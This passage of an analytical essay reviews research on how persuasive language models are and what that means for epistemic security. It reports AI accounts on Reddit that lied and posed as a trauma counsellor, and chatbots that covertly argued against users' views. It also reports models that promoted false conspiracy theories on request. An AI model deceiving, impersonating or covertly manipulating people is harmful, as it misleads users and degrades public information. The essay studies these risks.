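The misreading also affected how Dalmiere and colleagues planned their experiment. They converted the 81.2% into an expected effect size and calculated that they needed about 731 participants. The same conversion with 48.7% gives an effect about two-thirds as large, which would take more than twice as many participants to detect.

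They then report that they could not reproduce the benefit of personalization, because GPT-4's tailored texts changed readers' opinions no more than neutral texts did. But GPT-4 tailored every persuasive text it wrote, and no human persuaders took part. The experiment therefore could not compare GPT-4 using personal data with GPT-4 or people arguing without it, as a check of the EPFL results would require. Its participants also read fixed texts instead of debating. The null result is evidence that those GPT-4 texts were unpersuasive, but it does not show whether they would have done better or worse without the readers' profiles.

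## What can the study support in arguments about AI persuasion and epistemic security?

People often worry about AI persuasion as a threat to epistemic security. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a society's ability to avert threats to the processes that produce and distribute reliable information. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026) describes it as a society's ability "to yield and deal in reliable and trustworthy information". Both reports address crises such as pandemics, in which a democracy can only act together if people can find out what is going on.

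The argument that AI persuasion threatens epistemic security goes roughly like this:

1. AI can persuade people at least as well as other people can.
2. It can do so cheaply and for many people at once.
3. The effect survives outside experiments.
4. So those who deploy persuasive AI could distort what the public believes.

The EPFL experiment tested only the claim that AI persuades as well as people do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, cite it as evidence that some conversational AI may match or surpass ordinary people. Several of them work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which funded their research. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* includes the EPFL results among the comparisons it pools, but also cites the study in a warning about manipulation, a further conclusion that the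 experiment did not test. Dalmiere and colleagues cite it as evidence of the power of personalization, which it did not establish.

Salvi and colleagues go further than any of these, writing that concerns about personalization and AI persuasion "are warranted" and describing disinformation campaigns run by chatbots that adapt to each target. Their experiment did not include such a campaign, so this part of their argument needs other evidence.

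### Better than which people?

The study supports a narrow version of the claim that AI can out-persuade people. One model from 2023, given personal data, was more persuasive than untrained people who had about ten minutes and little reason to care about the outcome. Salvi and colleagues asked for tests against experts, such as competitive debaters and political campaigners.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues have since run such tests in four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a recent AI model, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

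| Human persuaders | Human effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, so they were very likely trying hard.

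Forty-three of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to human length and speed (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.7 to +1.6). Without those limits, it had produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters had written about 54 words and taken a minute and a half. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues infer that much of AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it can deliver.

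GPT-4 was limited to two sentences in the EPFL debates, so it had no such advantage in volume, but the results are compatible. An AI that ties with coached debaters is still well ahead of the randomly recruited workers, who are the closest match to the EPFL participants. So AI doesn't seem to need volume to beat ordinary people, though the limit may have made GPT-4 less persuasive.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and the AI about 21 pence more. Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that decisions about fractions of a pound may be a poor guide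 to larger donations. The canvassers were also typing to strangers, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that people may do better face to face or with someone who already trusts them.

The meta-analysis from December 2025 seems to contradict all this. It pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between LLMs and people (0.02 standard deviations in favour of the LLMs, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to +0.09). The most obvious explanation is that it covers older research. Its search ended in May 2025, the newest model it includes is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation.

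The average also hides differences between the studies, since about three-quarters of the variation in results reflected real differences rather than chance. When the meta-analysis considered model, format and topic together, LLMs did better against people in conversations than in single messages. But format alone made no significant difference, and 12 results are too few to separate the effects of all three. The meta-analysis is good evidence that LLMs had no general advantage over people in the early studies. It isn't much evidence about current models in conversation, for which the expert study is far more informative.

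### Cheap persuasion and targeted persuasion

The experiment by Salvi and colleagues illustrates why AI persuasion could be cheap, although it did not measure costs. GPT-4 worked from a short prompt, with no training in debate and no campaign staff, and the same prompt could be used for a million conversations. A campaign could give every voter the same chatbot, without using personal data, and still save most of the labour of canvassing.

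AI persuasion may save less money than it seems to. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reports an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that LLM-based persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is only about a quarter to a half because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which a chatbot doesn't eliminate.

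Targeting requires data about each person and adds to the threat only if the data make the arguments more persuasive, which the corrected EPFL result does not establish. Salvi and colleagues expect that personality traits, moral values or better prompts would produce stronger effects than the six survey answers they used. They may be right, but this is a prediction. Someone worried about cheap mass persuasion can therefore cite the EPFL study for the quality of the persuasion, but the study does not support warnings about a more powerful Cambridge Analytica.

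### From paid debates to ordinary life

Salvi and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and leave open how persuasive LLMs are "in the wild", because its conditions differed from those of ordinary online arguments. The debates followed a fixed sequence of opening, rebuttal and conclusion, which online arguments don't, and people online often know something about the person they are arguing with. The participants were also paid, knew they were in an experiment, and differed from both the US population and social media users.

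The EPFL researchers measured opinions only straight after the debate, an important limitation that they do not list. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect on donations had also become undetectable. A single conversation can evidently still affect opinions months later, but only slightly.

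A more basic problem is that an experiment provides the listener, so it doesn't test whether AI can attract one. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, places current AI between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and attracting an audience. Linch bases this estimate more on AI's modest visible impact than on the experiments.

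In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for that impact in the US midterm elections of November 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns experimenting with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to the chatbot and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand voters targeted. Engagement on that scale might matter in a very close race, but it is too small to be mass persuasion.

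Tadepalli's other evidence from the midterms is weaker. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements and then did worse than the polls had predicted. But advertisements are not conversations, and far too many other things affect an election to infer their effect from the result. Tadepalli also points out that none of the five influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject gained a real audience. Those operations date from 2024 or earlier, and OpenAI could only report the ones it had caught.

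The best evidence for the sceptics is a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

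Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. This seems right, although the design leaves it unclear whether quiet persuasion is ineffective or the policy just didn't come up often. An effect of one percentage point may also matter if the company behind a popular chatbot could produce it across an electorate.

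An experiment that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025 provides some evidence on the other side. During election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, people talked to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. According to Simon, the conversations changed people's preferences between candidates more than traditional video advertisements do, and Tadepalli puts the effect at several times that of a typical political advertisement. This answers the suspicion that AI can only shift opinions nobody cares much about, such as what to do with the penny, but the objection about attention remains, because these voters had also agreed to talk to a chatbot.

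Linch describes an experiment on people who had not agreed to take part. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts apparently changed more minds than 98% of the forum's real users. They also lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. The experiment was unethical, as Linch says, but a real manipulator would behave in much the same way. However, people go to that forum to have their views challenged, so they are an unusually receptive audience.

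On balance, the claim that the effect persists outside experiments holds for people who have a real conversation with a persuasive AI. It is uncertain how many people will have one, and the EPFL study provides no evidence on that.

### Persuasion toward false beliefs

Even very effective persuasion doesn't by itself distort what people believe. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them. Salvi and colleagues report no fact-check of GPT-4's arguments. Many of their propositions, such as whether to keep the penny, have no correct answer, so people aren't misinformed just because GPT-4 changed their minds about them.

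*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) directly tested persuasion about false beliefs. It asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had an LLM argue either for it or against it. The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories in those experiments as false.

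| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate information | 4.6 | 11.0 |

In the first two rows, the truth had no detectable advantage on average. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference, since the standard model agreed to promote the theories 97% of the time. But a simple instruction to be accurate removed about two-thirds of the rise in belief and hardly affected debunking. The model sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. When it did promote one, it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and omitting context.

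A fourth experiment compared newer models, with their normal safeguards in place. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 substantially raised belief in the theories. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. So whether an AI will spread falsehoods on request depends heavily on its developer's choices.

Two further findings are encouraging. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But the correction came immediately, and most people misled by a real campaign would not get one. Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a social media post before and after the conversation. Debunking reduced the share who would post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points, while no model raised it by more than 9 points when arguing for the theory. People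 seem more cautious about what they say in public than about what they come to believe privately.

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues on what makes AI persuasive, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the expert study, how strongly people felt that their partner had made things up barely correlated with how much the partner had got wrong (a correlation of 0.05). If listeners can't tell when a model is wrong, its accuracy depends on the people who build and instruct it.

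### Platform measures and counter-arguments

Salvi and colleagues urge online platforms to take measures against AI-driven persuasion, but their one concrete proposal is to have LLMs write personalized counter-arguments for people who might come across deceptive posts. The debunking results suggest that these counter-arguments would work on people who engaged with them. But the case for personalizing them is no stronger than the case for personalizing propaganda, and getting people's attention would be just as hard.

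Disclosure is another option, and it needs no counter-argument. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants discussed one of 60 British policy issues with a persuasive chatbot, and some first saw a card revealing its aim and exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more, whereas a simple label had little effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before the conversation also helps. Companies could build either measure into their own chatbots, but neither would do much about accounts like those on r/ChangeMyView, whose operators have strong reasons to hide what they are doing.
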